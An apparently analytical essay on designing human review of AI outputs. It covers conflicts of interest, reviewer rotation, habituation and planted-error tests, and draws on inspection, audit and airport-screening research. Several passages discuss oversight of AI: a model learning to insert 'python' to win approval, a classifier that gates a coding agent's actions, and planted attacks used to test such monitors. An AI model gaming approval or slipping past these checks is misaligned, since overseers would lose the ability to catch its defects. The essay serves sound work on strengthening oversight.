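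Hiding the author's name guards against favouritism. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) examined 37,073 applications for European research grants. Reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their country of work or citizenship, and further analysis suggested that better information about these applicants was unlikely to be the reason. Shared gender had a smaller effect. For AI outputs, the review screen should hide the names of the model, the supplier and the product team. Reviewers may still recognise a model's style. They also can't take a supplier's poor record into account, but the central office can use that record to decide how many of the supplier's items to check.

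Isolating reviewers will not correct an error that working conditions produce in all of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that such conditions can shift preferences in the same direction even when people judge independently. The paper does not measure this effect, but 40 reviewers with the same tight deadline might all favour the shorter answer.

### Reviewers who ask a language model

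A reviewer who judges alone and has no ties to anyone who gains from an approval may still paste the item into a chatbot. The verdict then depends on the same kind of system that is under review, and perhaps on the model that wrote the item. A model that missed a fault while writing may miss it again while judging. Language models can be poor judges in other ways too. Wu tested fifteen of them and found that they almost always complied under explicit social pressure.

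The practice is common in paid online work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers overlook some cases. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

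Rates of suspected language model use vary widely between recruitment platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and flagged anyone who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted to using a language model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Although they could not confirm individual cases, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers may have been clicking at random, the choice of where to recruit clearly matters.

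It is hard to catch individuals using AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed the practice, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. OpenAI's guidelines for people who audit other contractors also list fast work as a warning sign, according to International Business Times Australia. But the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although that difference could be due to chance. Fast work is a reasonable sign of carelessness but a poor sign of AI use. The OpenAI guidelines also forbid auditors to use AI detection tools, on the grounds that these are unreliable, and advise auditors to judge the overall pattern.

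A rating leaves even less to examine than written text, because the reviewer only clicks. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for reviewers who copy a language model's ratings. The company first asks a model to judge the same items, then looks at the ones the model would approve. If two careful reviewers both reject one of these items, they have probably seen something the model missed. A reviewer's score is how often they agree with a colleague on the same item, minus how often their verdict on one item matches the colleague's verdict on a different item. A reviewer who copies the model approves everything in this group, so the two rates are equal and the score is about zero.

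On a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, an honest worker outscored a cheat about 85% of the time under this method, compared with 65 to 70% under simpler methods. The cheats were simulated and the models are now old. The method works best when the company uses the same model as the cheats, and someone who blends their own judgement with the model's could escape detection. Some honest workers also scored below the average cheat, so a low score justifies a closer look at someone's work but is not enough to dismiss them.

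Companies can also try to discourage AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none in 50, too small a change to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they blocked copying and pasting, at least 27% of participants still appeared to use a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. A polite request takes little effort and may also stop some AI agents. When the researchers tested three agents in February 2026, Claude refused all 30 attempts at the survey that asked for human answers, and Gemini refused every version. Perplexity completed seven of 30.

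Some reviewers will break rules they have agreed to, even when they are professionals with reputations to protect. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the machine-learning conference let its reviewers choose between a ban on language models and limited use, such as help with understanding a paper. Authors could insist on the ban, and the organisers matched papers with reviewers accordingly. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke rules they had explicitly agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to them. Of the 506, 51 had used a model for more than half of their reviews. According to *AI's latest casualty*, the organisers had put a watermark in the papers' files that a model would read but a person would not see. A rating tool could hide text in test items in the same way, but the text would have to change the verdict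 itself, since there is no written review to inspect.

ICLR, another machine-learning conference, holds reviewers responsible for false claims and invented references in their reviews, including those that a language model produced. This rule suits work where someone can show that a verdict is wrong, but it is less useful for preferences, because a model's answer may look reasonable without being the reviewer's own.

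The example team could allow translation and fact-finding tools, ban asking an AI for a verdict, and ask reviewers to declare what they used. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned of AI use because workers told them. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI to complete a task, which gives its contractors a strong reason not to disclose it. A company that wants honest declarations should not punish reviewers for making them.

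### The case against full separation

Reviewers from outside the product team know less about its work. An engineer on the team may know that an alarming command is harmless because it runs only on test data. The team can attach such facts to the item in writing, without recommending a verdict, but some knowledge takes months to acquire. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors must first learn a client's affairs.

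Separation also costs more. The Gujarat auditors' fee nearly doubled, not counting the cost of back-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Those benefits come from cleaner air and water, so a company reviewing chatbot answers would have to estimate for itself what a missed defect costs.

A more serious worry is that outsiders may reject too much, because the delay affects someone else. Suppose they raised the example team's detection rate from 70% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%. They would catch 24 more defects a week and wrongly reject 1,176 more sound items, or 49 for each extra defect caught. That is well worth it if the defect would delete customer data, but not if it is a wrong date format. In training, the reward for sound work, d − f, would still be 0.65.

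Some outsiders gain from rejections. In the grant programme studied in *Community review*, 65% of reviewers had competing projects, and they gave significantly lower scores than the other reviewers. They also knew less about the projects they judged, which may explain part of the gap. A company should therefore not ask one data supplier to judge another's work, and it should count false alarms as well as missed defects when it decides whose contract to renew.

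Full separation makes most sense for critical defects and for items that the company pays for on acceptance. For minor defects, a product team can reasonably keep its own reviewers if the central office back-checks a random sample of their approvals and the product team has no say in who does the back-checking.

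## Assigning and rotating reviewers

Reviewers who gain nothing from an approval can still grow lenient after months of judging the same product team's work. They come to know the team, and may give it the benefit of the doubt or look only where they found faults before. Reviewers can also become habituated, scrutinising items less after approving many similar ones, no matter who made them. Meanwhile, the team learns what one reviewer dislikes and fixes only that, and a model in training can do the same. The usual remedy is to rotate reviewers on a schedule among the teams, models or suppliers whose work they judge.

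Rotating reviewers takes time and loses knowledge they have built up. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled examples of social influence got steadily faster with practice. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement among the others did not improve. Going by those figures, a reviewer who moves loses more speed than judgement. But approving changes to a company's code takes more background than labelling text, so the loss there is probably larger.

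### Inspectors who come back

The largest body of evidence comes from restaurant hygiene inspections. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition* (2014, revised 2018), studied 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. The same inspector typically visited a restaurant three or four times before a new one arrived. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations per visit, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. They reported 37% more critical violations.

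Bribery is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate office set the amount, and an owner willing to bribe an inspector had good reason to do so on the first visit. The gap also wasn't caused by the state sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, since it remained when Jin and Lee used only the changes that followed from inspectors retiring or joining.

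That left two explanations. Inspectors have different standards, so a restaurant may prepare for the one it expects and be cited for more violations by another, or inspectors may look less carefully when they return. Jin and Lee estimated each inspector's strictness from their whole record and adjusted for it. A new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, and Jin and Lee attribute this mainly to attention. Preparing for the wrong inspector had little effect. Even when the new inspector was 65% stricter than the last, it added only about 2% to the critical violations found and nothing to the other two classes of violation.

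Restaurants may be a poor guide on that last point, because a learning algorithm searches for whatever earns approval far more persistently than a cook does. The model that learned to put "python" in its answers is an example.

Nearly all of the decline in Florida came between an inspector's first and second visits. Inspectors reported 0.29 fewer critical violations on their second visit than on their first, but only 0.013 fewer on their third than on their second. Some of the decline may reflect a sensible saving of effort, because returning inspectors know where the problems usually are. That justification applies less to reviewers of AI outputs, since a model's weak spots can change with every update.

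A violation count cannot show whether the extra violations were real or important. Ball, Siemsen and Shah used a better measure, product recalls, in their study of medical device factories. They compared 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration with 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Ball told Today's Medical Developments that recalls are hard to manipulate, whereas a fall in violations may only mean that the factory has improved. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports that an inspector's findings predicted recalls well on a first visit but much less well on repeat visits. The researchers used past inspections to estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but nobody had tried the schedule.

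The figure is smaller for audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits reported an average of 6.5 violations each.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
| --- | --- |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
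| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | about 2% more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |

The auditing company assigned people by language and availability, so it probably did not send returning auditors to better factories. The effect of a returning auditor may be small partly because 63% of the audits used teams of two or more, and a returning auditor often worked with someone new. The payment effect is consistent with the Gujarat results, though here payment was not randomly assigned.

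Being new to a site is different from being new to the job, and the two studies conflict on whether inexperience in the job helps. Florida inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections found 18–27% more violations than their colleagues. In the factories, longer-serving teams found more violations, though each extra year added less. A company therefore shouldn't assume that novice reviewers will catch the most errors.

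### Reviewers of AI-written code

The closest evidence on AI outputs comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Each person reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

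Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and developers updated all four main agents during 2025. If the code improved, the reviewers were right to approve more of it. The fall in comments fits either explanation, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

The comparison with human-written code in the same projects has the same weakness. Approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about all code. But the figures would look the same if the AI agents were improving and the human programmers were not.

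A better argument for habituation comes from Yu and colleagues' estimates, for 343 of the reviewers, of how approval changed with the number of reviews a person had done and with the date. Experience accounted for the rise, and the date for almost none of it. If better code had caused the rise, approval should have risen with the date. However, a person's review count and the date increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and half of the 400 reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer. I think habituation is plausible here, but the size of the effect is unknown.

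Other evidence is thin and mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI-written changes in public projects that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026. This was close to the 14% for human-written changes, so oversight improved on that measure. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and for two of them long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most. They may have stopped deliberating, or the texts in those batches may have been similar.

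No one appears to have published a field trial of rotating the people who review AI outputs. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation without testing it, and one of their results counts against the simplest form, moving reviewers between models. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If habituation carries over from one model to the next, switching models will not restore reviewers' attention. However, the result is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and approvals of a fourth agent, Cursor, fell.

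A bigger change of work might do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, so that someone who approves AI-written code would also write some code alone. Working unassisted could also protect their skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

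### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Financial auditing has the longest history of compulsory rotation, and its record is disputed. In the European Union, the partner who leads a company's audit must step down after seven years and stay away for three. The audit firm must leave after ten years, though some extensions are allowed, and stay away for four. The United States requires only the partner to change. Researchers can therefore compare the effects of replacing one person with those of replacing an organisation.

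Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 annual observations of companies in 29 European countries, where auditors must publish the issues they considered most significant. Those issues changed considerably when the audit firm changed but only marginally when the partner did, and the effect of a new firm appeared only in its first year. The measure shows that new firms looked at different things, but not whether they found more errors.

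American evidence on rotating audit partners is also discouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no sign that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. Audit hours rose after a change while fees fell. The sample covered 2,385 compulsory partner changes among 3,300 clients of the six biggest firms, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that switching firms was more disruptive than a compulsory change of partner and more likely to affect quality.

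Other studies in Federsel's review had mixed results. In Italy, Horton and colleagues attributed better audits to changing partners and found that changing firms added no further benefit. Cameran and colleagues, also in Italy, found that audits were worse in the first years after a change of firm, even though the new firms spent more hours on them. In the United States, Laurion and colleagues found that new partners uncovered more past misstatements, while Kuang and colleagues found that misstatements became more likely. In South Korea, Kwon and colleagues found that changing firms had no effect, while Kim and colleagues found an improvement.

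Part of the explanation may be that little else changes when a firm replaces only the partner. The rest of the team and the firm's methods stay the same, and the new partner can read all the old files. Some firms also have the new partner shadow the old one before the handover. Replacing one member of a review group is like changing the partner, while replacing the whole group, or the data supplier that employs it, is like changing the firm. Replacing reviewers gradually should therefore preserve knowledge well, but it should a bring fresh look only if the company is careful about what newcomers see.

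Expecting to be rotated can also improve people's work. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) found that a bank's loan officers reported more accurately, and gave more bad news about borrowers, when they expected to be replaced by a colleague, who might discover what they had left out. Lennox and colleagues found that audits in China were better both in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first year.

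Rotation depends on records that someone can check. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) point out in *Costs of Job Rotation* that if the information behind a decision is unverifiable, managers cannot tell whether the old loan officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, and both can slacken. Reviewers on a rotation should therefore record the evidence for each verdict, at least on checkable items.

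### Drawing items at random

A company has to decide how to assign items to reviewers before it decides how often to rotate them. If any qualified reviewer can judge any item, software can assign reviewers at random. When an author's work can go to any of the 40 members of the example team, each member reviews on average one in 40 of that author's items, so the author gains little by studying one reviewer's tastes. Random assignment also prevents reviewers from choosing the easy items.

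Random assignment makes a rotation schedule almost unnecessary for work that needs little background. In a simulation of the Florida inspections, random assignment within districts sent a new inspector on more than 80% of visits, up from 27%, and raised the number of violations found by 11–18%. Inspectors would have had to travel further, but reviewers who receive their work through software would not. Random assignment doesn't stop reviewers from becoming habituated to the work as a whole, because they still see the same kind of item all day.

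Random assignment also makes reviewers comparable. At the team's usual error rates, each reviewer flags about 6.3% of items, or 189 in ten weeks, and random variation would usually keep the count between about 162 and 216. Someone who flags only 120 is applying a different standard or missing things. If reviewers chose their own items, the low count might only mean that they chose easy ones. A company that compares two models should have the same people judge both, because reviewers can differ greatly in strictness. Among Florida's inspectors, the estimated gap between the most lenient and the strictest, leaving out a few outliers, was about 22 violations per visit, when the average visit found 7.9.

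Where items need special knowledge, the draw has to be limited to reviewers who have shown, on items with known answers, that they can judge that kind of work. If learning the product takes weeks, it makes sense to keep a small group on it and rotate people through that group.

### A schedule for the example team

Suppose the 40 reviewers form eight groups of five, each handling 1,500 items a week from one product area. Within a group, software assigns items at random. Every two weeks, the longest-serving member of each group leaves and someone from another group takes the place. One group then looks like this:

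| Start of week | Leaves | Joins | Members for the next two weeks, newest first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | F | F, E, D, C, B |
| 3 | B | G | G, F, E, D, C |
| 5 | C | H | H, G, F, E, D |
| 7 | D | I | I, H, G, F, E |
| 9 | E | J | J, I, H, G, F |
| 11 | F | K | K, J, I, H, G |

F joins in week 1 and leaves at the start of week 11. The maximum tenure is the group size times the interval between changes, which here is five times two weeks, or ten weeks. Four of the five reviewers always have at least two weeks' experience of the work. If the product takes longer to learn, a change every four weeks gives a maximum tenure of 20 weeks.

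Eight people move on each changeover day, and software should draw their destinations at random. If they all moved to the next group along instead, the five members of a group would follow one another and be together again in that next group by week nine.

The draw should exclude the group a reviewer is leaving and the one they were in before that, so that nobody returns to a group for at least 20 weeks. With eight interchangeable groups, each person still has six possible destinations. If only 15 of the 40 reviewers can review code, they fill three groups and the rule leaves each of them one destination. The company then has to accept a ten-week gap or train more people to review code.

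Long gaps between assignments are also a problem because skills fade. Gan and Gan describe an American rule that requires nuclear reactor operators who have worked too few shifts in a quarter to complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming their duties. A returning reviewer could similarly start with a few hours of answer-key items.

On changeover day, the departing reviewer spends half a day with the newcomer. Written handover notes should explain the product, its rules and tools, and harmless things that look alarming. They should omit past verdicts and opinions about whether the team's work is usually good, because a newcomer who reads that a supplier is reliable no longer brings a fully independent view. Newcomers can find examples of defects in the answer key.

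The central office still keeps the old verdicts and can use them for a back-check. During the newcomer's first week, software mixes in 20 items that the departing member already judged, without marking them as repeats. Departing reviewers then know that a successor will see some of their work, an expectation that seemed to make the loan officers more candid. Where the two verdicts differ, a third person should look at the evidence.

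If each newcomer loses a day's work (60 items) to the handover and a slow start, and the person leaving loses 30 items, each move uses the time needed to review 110 items, including the 20 repeated items. With eight moves every two weeks, rotation would use the time for 880 out of 24,000 items, which is 3.7% of the team's capacity, or about the work of one and a half reviewers.

The benefit is much less certain. If newcomers caught 15% more defects for their first two weeks, as the Florida figures might suggest, the team would catch 3% more, or five more defects a week, because only one reviewer in five is new. If newcomers caught 4% more, as in the factory audits, the team would catch about one more a week. Spending the same hours on second reviews of randomly chosen approvals would catch about two more, if the second reviewers' mistakes were independent of the first reviewers'. It is therefore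 unclear whether newcomers' extra attention justifies the schedule by itself. The case for the schedule also depends on authors being unable to learn one reviewer's tastes and on reviewers expecting a successor.

Ten weeks may also be far too long to prevent habituation. A reviewer on this team judges 3,000 items in that time, while half of the participants in Yu and colleagues' study did 17 reviews or fewer. If scrutiny declines with the number of items, the decline could begin on the first day, and breaks and shorter sessions would then help more than a change of group. If it declines over months, ten weeks could be about right.

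### Testing whether rotation helps

The example team could test whether rotation helps reviewers catch more defects by starting it in some groups before others. If all 40 reviewers started together and caught more defects afterwards, the cause might be a new model whose faults were easier to see. With a staggered start, the groups still waiting show what would have happened without rotation. Gan and Gan propose a similar design, with teams starting in random order, for studying how reviewers keep their skill under automation.

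Exchanging members takes at least two groups, so the groups should start rotating in pairs. All eight groups keep fixed members for the first ten weeks. One pair, chosen by lot, then starts rotating in each of weeks 11, 21, 31 and 41, and the test ends after week 50. Until the second pair starts, the first pair can only trade members with each other, so the 20-week gap can't apply yet.

The test should measure the detection rate on planted errors, which are items with a known defect that the company slips unannounced into ordinary work. It also needs sound items with known answers, because newcomers may reject more of everything. Suppose each reviewer receives five planted errors a week, so that each group judges 250 in ten weeks. Even if only chance and the calendar affected the groups' results, the estimated effect of rotation would have a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points.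 The 3% gain calculated above would raise a 70% detection rate by only 2 points, so a test lasting nearly a year could easily miss it.

Once every group rotates, the company can make a more sensitive comparison between reviewers who are new to a group and those about to leave it. At any time, eight reviewers are in their first two weeks with a group and eight are in their last two. Because reviewers move on a schedule, the same people pass through both positions, and over a year each position accounts for about 2,000 planted errors. The margin on the difference is again about 3 points, but a 15% advantage for newcomers would now appear in full, as a gap of about 10 points. If newcomers do worse, the company should lengthen the tenure. If they do better and the advantage disappears by the third week, more frequent changes may be worthwhile. Only the staggered start, not this comparison, can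 measure any extra care that all reviewers take because they expect a successor.

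## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can tell whether rotation or any other change helps only if it knows how many defects its reviewers miss. The example team's 72 missed defects a week are known only because the team is invented. A real company with the same figures could check which of the 756 items its reviewers flag each week are defective, but the missed defects would be among the 11,244 items they approve.

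The approval rate does not reveal how many defects reviewers miss. Reviewers who flagged 6.3% of items at random would have the same approval rate as the example team but catch about 15 defects a week instead of 168. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading. That may be true, but most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and careful users would approve nearly all of them too.

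Review speed is an equally ambiguous sign of whether reviewers are catching errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work gets harder. But practice also makes people faster, and the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment caught fewer faults in the later programs despite spending longer on them. Agreement between reviewers is no more reliable, because two reviewers who miss every defect can still have a kappa of 0.81.

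Planted errors avoid these problems because the company knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the item. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the time they spend per item and the share of AI decisions they override.

Planted errors work only for judgements that can be checked. When reviewers compare two answers, the test can be a pair in which the more confident answer contains a known mistake. A reviewer who judges that answer more accurate has missed the mistake.

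### How to plant errors

Suppose the example team's central office adds six planted errors a week to each reviewer's 300 ordinary items. The team then has 240 planted errors, the same as the number of real defects, and the defective share rises from 2% to about 3.9% (480 of 12,240 items). Judging the planted errors adds 2% to the reviewers' work. The higher share may also make reviewers slightly more alert, because people tend to overlook rare things.

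The office should take planted errors from its own past failures, including user-reported faults and near misses, and from the current model's outputs. Past failures alone would over-represent defects that people eventually notice, and some will be faults that newer models no longer make. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of current outputs, with far more time than a reviewer gets. For old cases whose right answer is uncertain, Reid and colleagues similarly suggest settling the answer without time pressure, then seeing what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

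Some defects are omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may miss different errors, but a company that plants only wrong figures won't learn whether its reviewers notice a missing warning.

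Planted errors should match ordinary work in length, layout and difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes tests on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with 357 injected errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A company can therefore improve its score by choosing easier errors. If the example team's reviewers catch 90% of obvious defects and 50% of subtle ones, they will score 70% on an even mix and 90% on obvious defects alone. The office should keep the mix constant and report the rates for obvious and subtle defects separately. It should also plant more critical defects than ordinary work contains, because otherwise it will have too few to measure.

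A reviewer who flagged everything would catch every planted error, so the office also needs items known to be sound to measure false alarms. Experts can pick six items a week from each reviewer's ordinary queue and confirm that they are sound, which adds nothing to the reviewer's load. If the office makes planted errors by editing good outputs, it should also make harmless edits to some of the sound items. Otherwise, reviewers could learn to spot the editing instead of the error.

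Software should insert the errors at random times. If the six errors in 306 items were placed one in every block of 51, a reviewer who had just found one could relax until the next block. Random timing also spreads the errors over the whole shift, so the office can see whether reviewers catch fewer towards the end.

Neither reviewers nor their managers should have the answer key, since managers want their teams to score well. Tests run by local staff can leak, as may have happened at US airports. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had for local staff, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). TSA officials suspected that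 the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials said it was difficult to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. For AI outputs, the central office can hold the key, but it must make sure that no file name, date or ID number on the review screen reveals which items are planted.

Removing the planted items afterwards matters even more. At their usual detection rate, the example team's reviewers approve 72 of the 240 planted errors each week. Leaving those 72 in would double the number of defects that the company releases or trains on.

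For an approval gate, the safest planted request has no real action behind it, so approving it does nothing. For other items, the office can keep a register of planted items outside the review tool, and the release software can hold each approved item until it has checked the register. If the register is unavailable, the item should wait. Training data need a separate check, since a company may build a training set from old review logs. Each week the number of planted items removed should equal the number inserted. The office should also delete planted items from the records of the product team whose queue they appeared in, or that team will be blamed for them.

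Finally, the office has to retire planted errors that reviewers may recognise. If it uses each one five times, always with different reviewers, the example team needs 48 new ones a week, which take 24 hours of expert time at half an hour each. If reviewers catch an error more often on its fifth use than on its first, they have probably been telling each other about it.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier that can approve or block Claude Code's actions by planting attacks in records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic one set of attacks and kept another secret, so that familiarity with the attacks would not distort the results. After Anthropic's changes, the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement did not depend on Anthropic having seen them.

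### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted errors for more than 20 years. Their method, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projected one. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. TSA managers must check screeners' scores every month and send anyone below a target for more training.

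The best evidence that the scores measure real skill comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They compared scores from 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real prohibited items. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The average success rate was 79%, so a screener with that score would pass about 85% of the time.

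The link is modest, and one earlier study found it in only one of two datasets. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% on projected threats would catch 90% of actual ones. They consider the scores good enough to compare screeners or track performance over time.

Projected threats can be easier to spot because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers gave 83 other screeners a simulated screening task with 600 of these images. Threats at an odd angle to everything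 around them were easier to spot, but they raised the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point.

The simplicity of the bags mattered more. When the researchers left out the simplest bags and trays, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A company could similarly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch if it plants errors in short, simple outputs.

Individual scores also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job, and that took 214 images on average. At six planted errors a week, a member of the example team would need 17 weeks to reach 100 and 36 weeks to reach 214. Fewer planted errors would be enough if the reviewers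 differed more in skill than the screeners did.

Reliability fell during the four years as the average score rose towards and then above 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot separate good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the pictures, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. Screeners' scores on odd and even days had a correlation of only 0.33 after seven months with easy images of cabin baggage, compared with 0.70 after one month with harder images of checked baggage.

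Half of the planted images in the checked-baggage study showed harmless bags, so Hofer and Schwaninger could also measure false alarms. Cabin-baggage systems cannot measure false alarms properly because they add threats to real bags. There, the share of ordinary bags that a screener flagged ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener near the top of that range may catch more threats simply by flagging more bags.

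Even an established testing programme can lapse without anyone noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no threat projection scores for 2013. TSA attributed the gaps in its data partly to new X-ray machines with incompatible software, which had left threat projection switched off for long periods. A company that changes its review software should check that planted errors still reach the reviewers.

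The airport research gives a company some reason to trust comparisons between reviewers or between months, but less reason to trust the detection rate itself. Airport screening is only loosely similar to AI review, because a screener can see a gun in an image, while a reviewer may have to open a source to discover that a claim is false.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code can ask its user before it acts or leave the decision to the classifier that Apollo tested. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that the classifier would become the default for most individual and team plans, and published a study comparing it with asking the user.

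Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command could do no harm.

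The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The basic design is good because each tester was given only one planted command and so had no chance to learn what to look for. The low rate is also believable, since a quarter of the product's interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

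However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study can't show which effect was larger.

More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, meaning how often they rejected safe prompts. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe prompts at that rate, blocking 13.6% of dangerous ones shows that at least some testers were reading the prompts. If they also rejected 13.6% of safe prompts, their answers were unrelated to danger. The announcement also omits the classifier's false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

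The fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked quickly from the start. Habituation is the more natural explanation, but the study would have needed several planted commands per person to show it directly.

Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product, and it tested the kind of command that its classifier is built to stop, so an independent repeat would be useful, especially of the 89%. The 13.6% detection rate is so low that the true rate would still be poor unless the bias were very large. I think the study shows convincingly that people can approve almost everything and miss most of the danger. It is weaker evidence about reviewers like the example team's, who judge outputs as their main job, because the testers met each prompt as an interruption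 to other work. A decision to replace a human gate would need more evidence than these two detection rates.

AI companies also employ people to check the agent activity that automated monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that no one has published a comparable test of these reviewers. As a precedent, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples. They propose planting flaws throughout a company's agent activity and reporting the share that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch.

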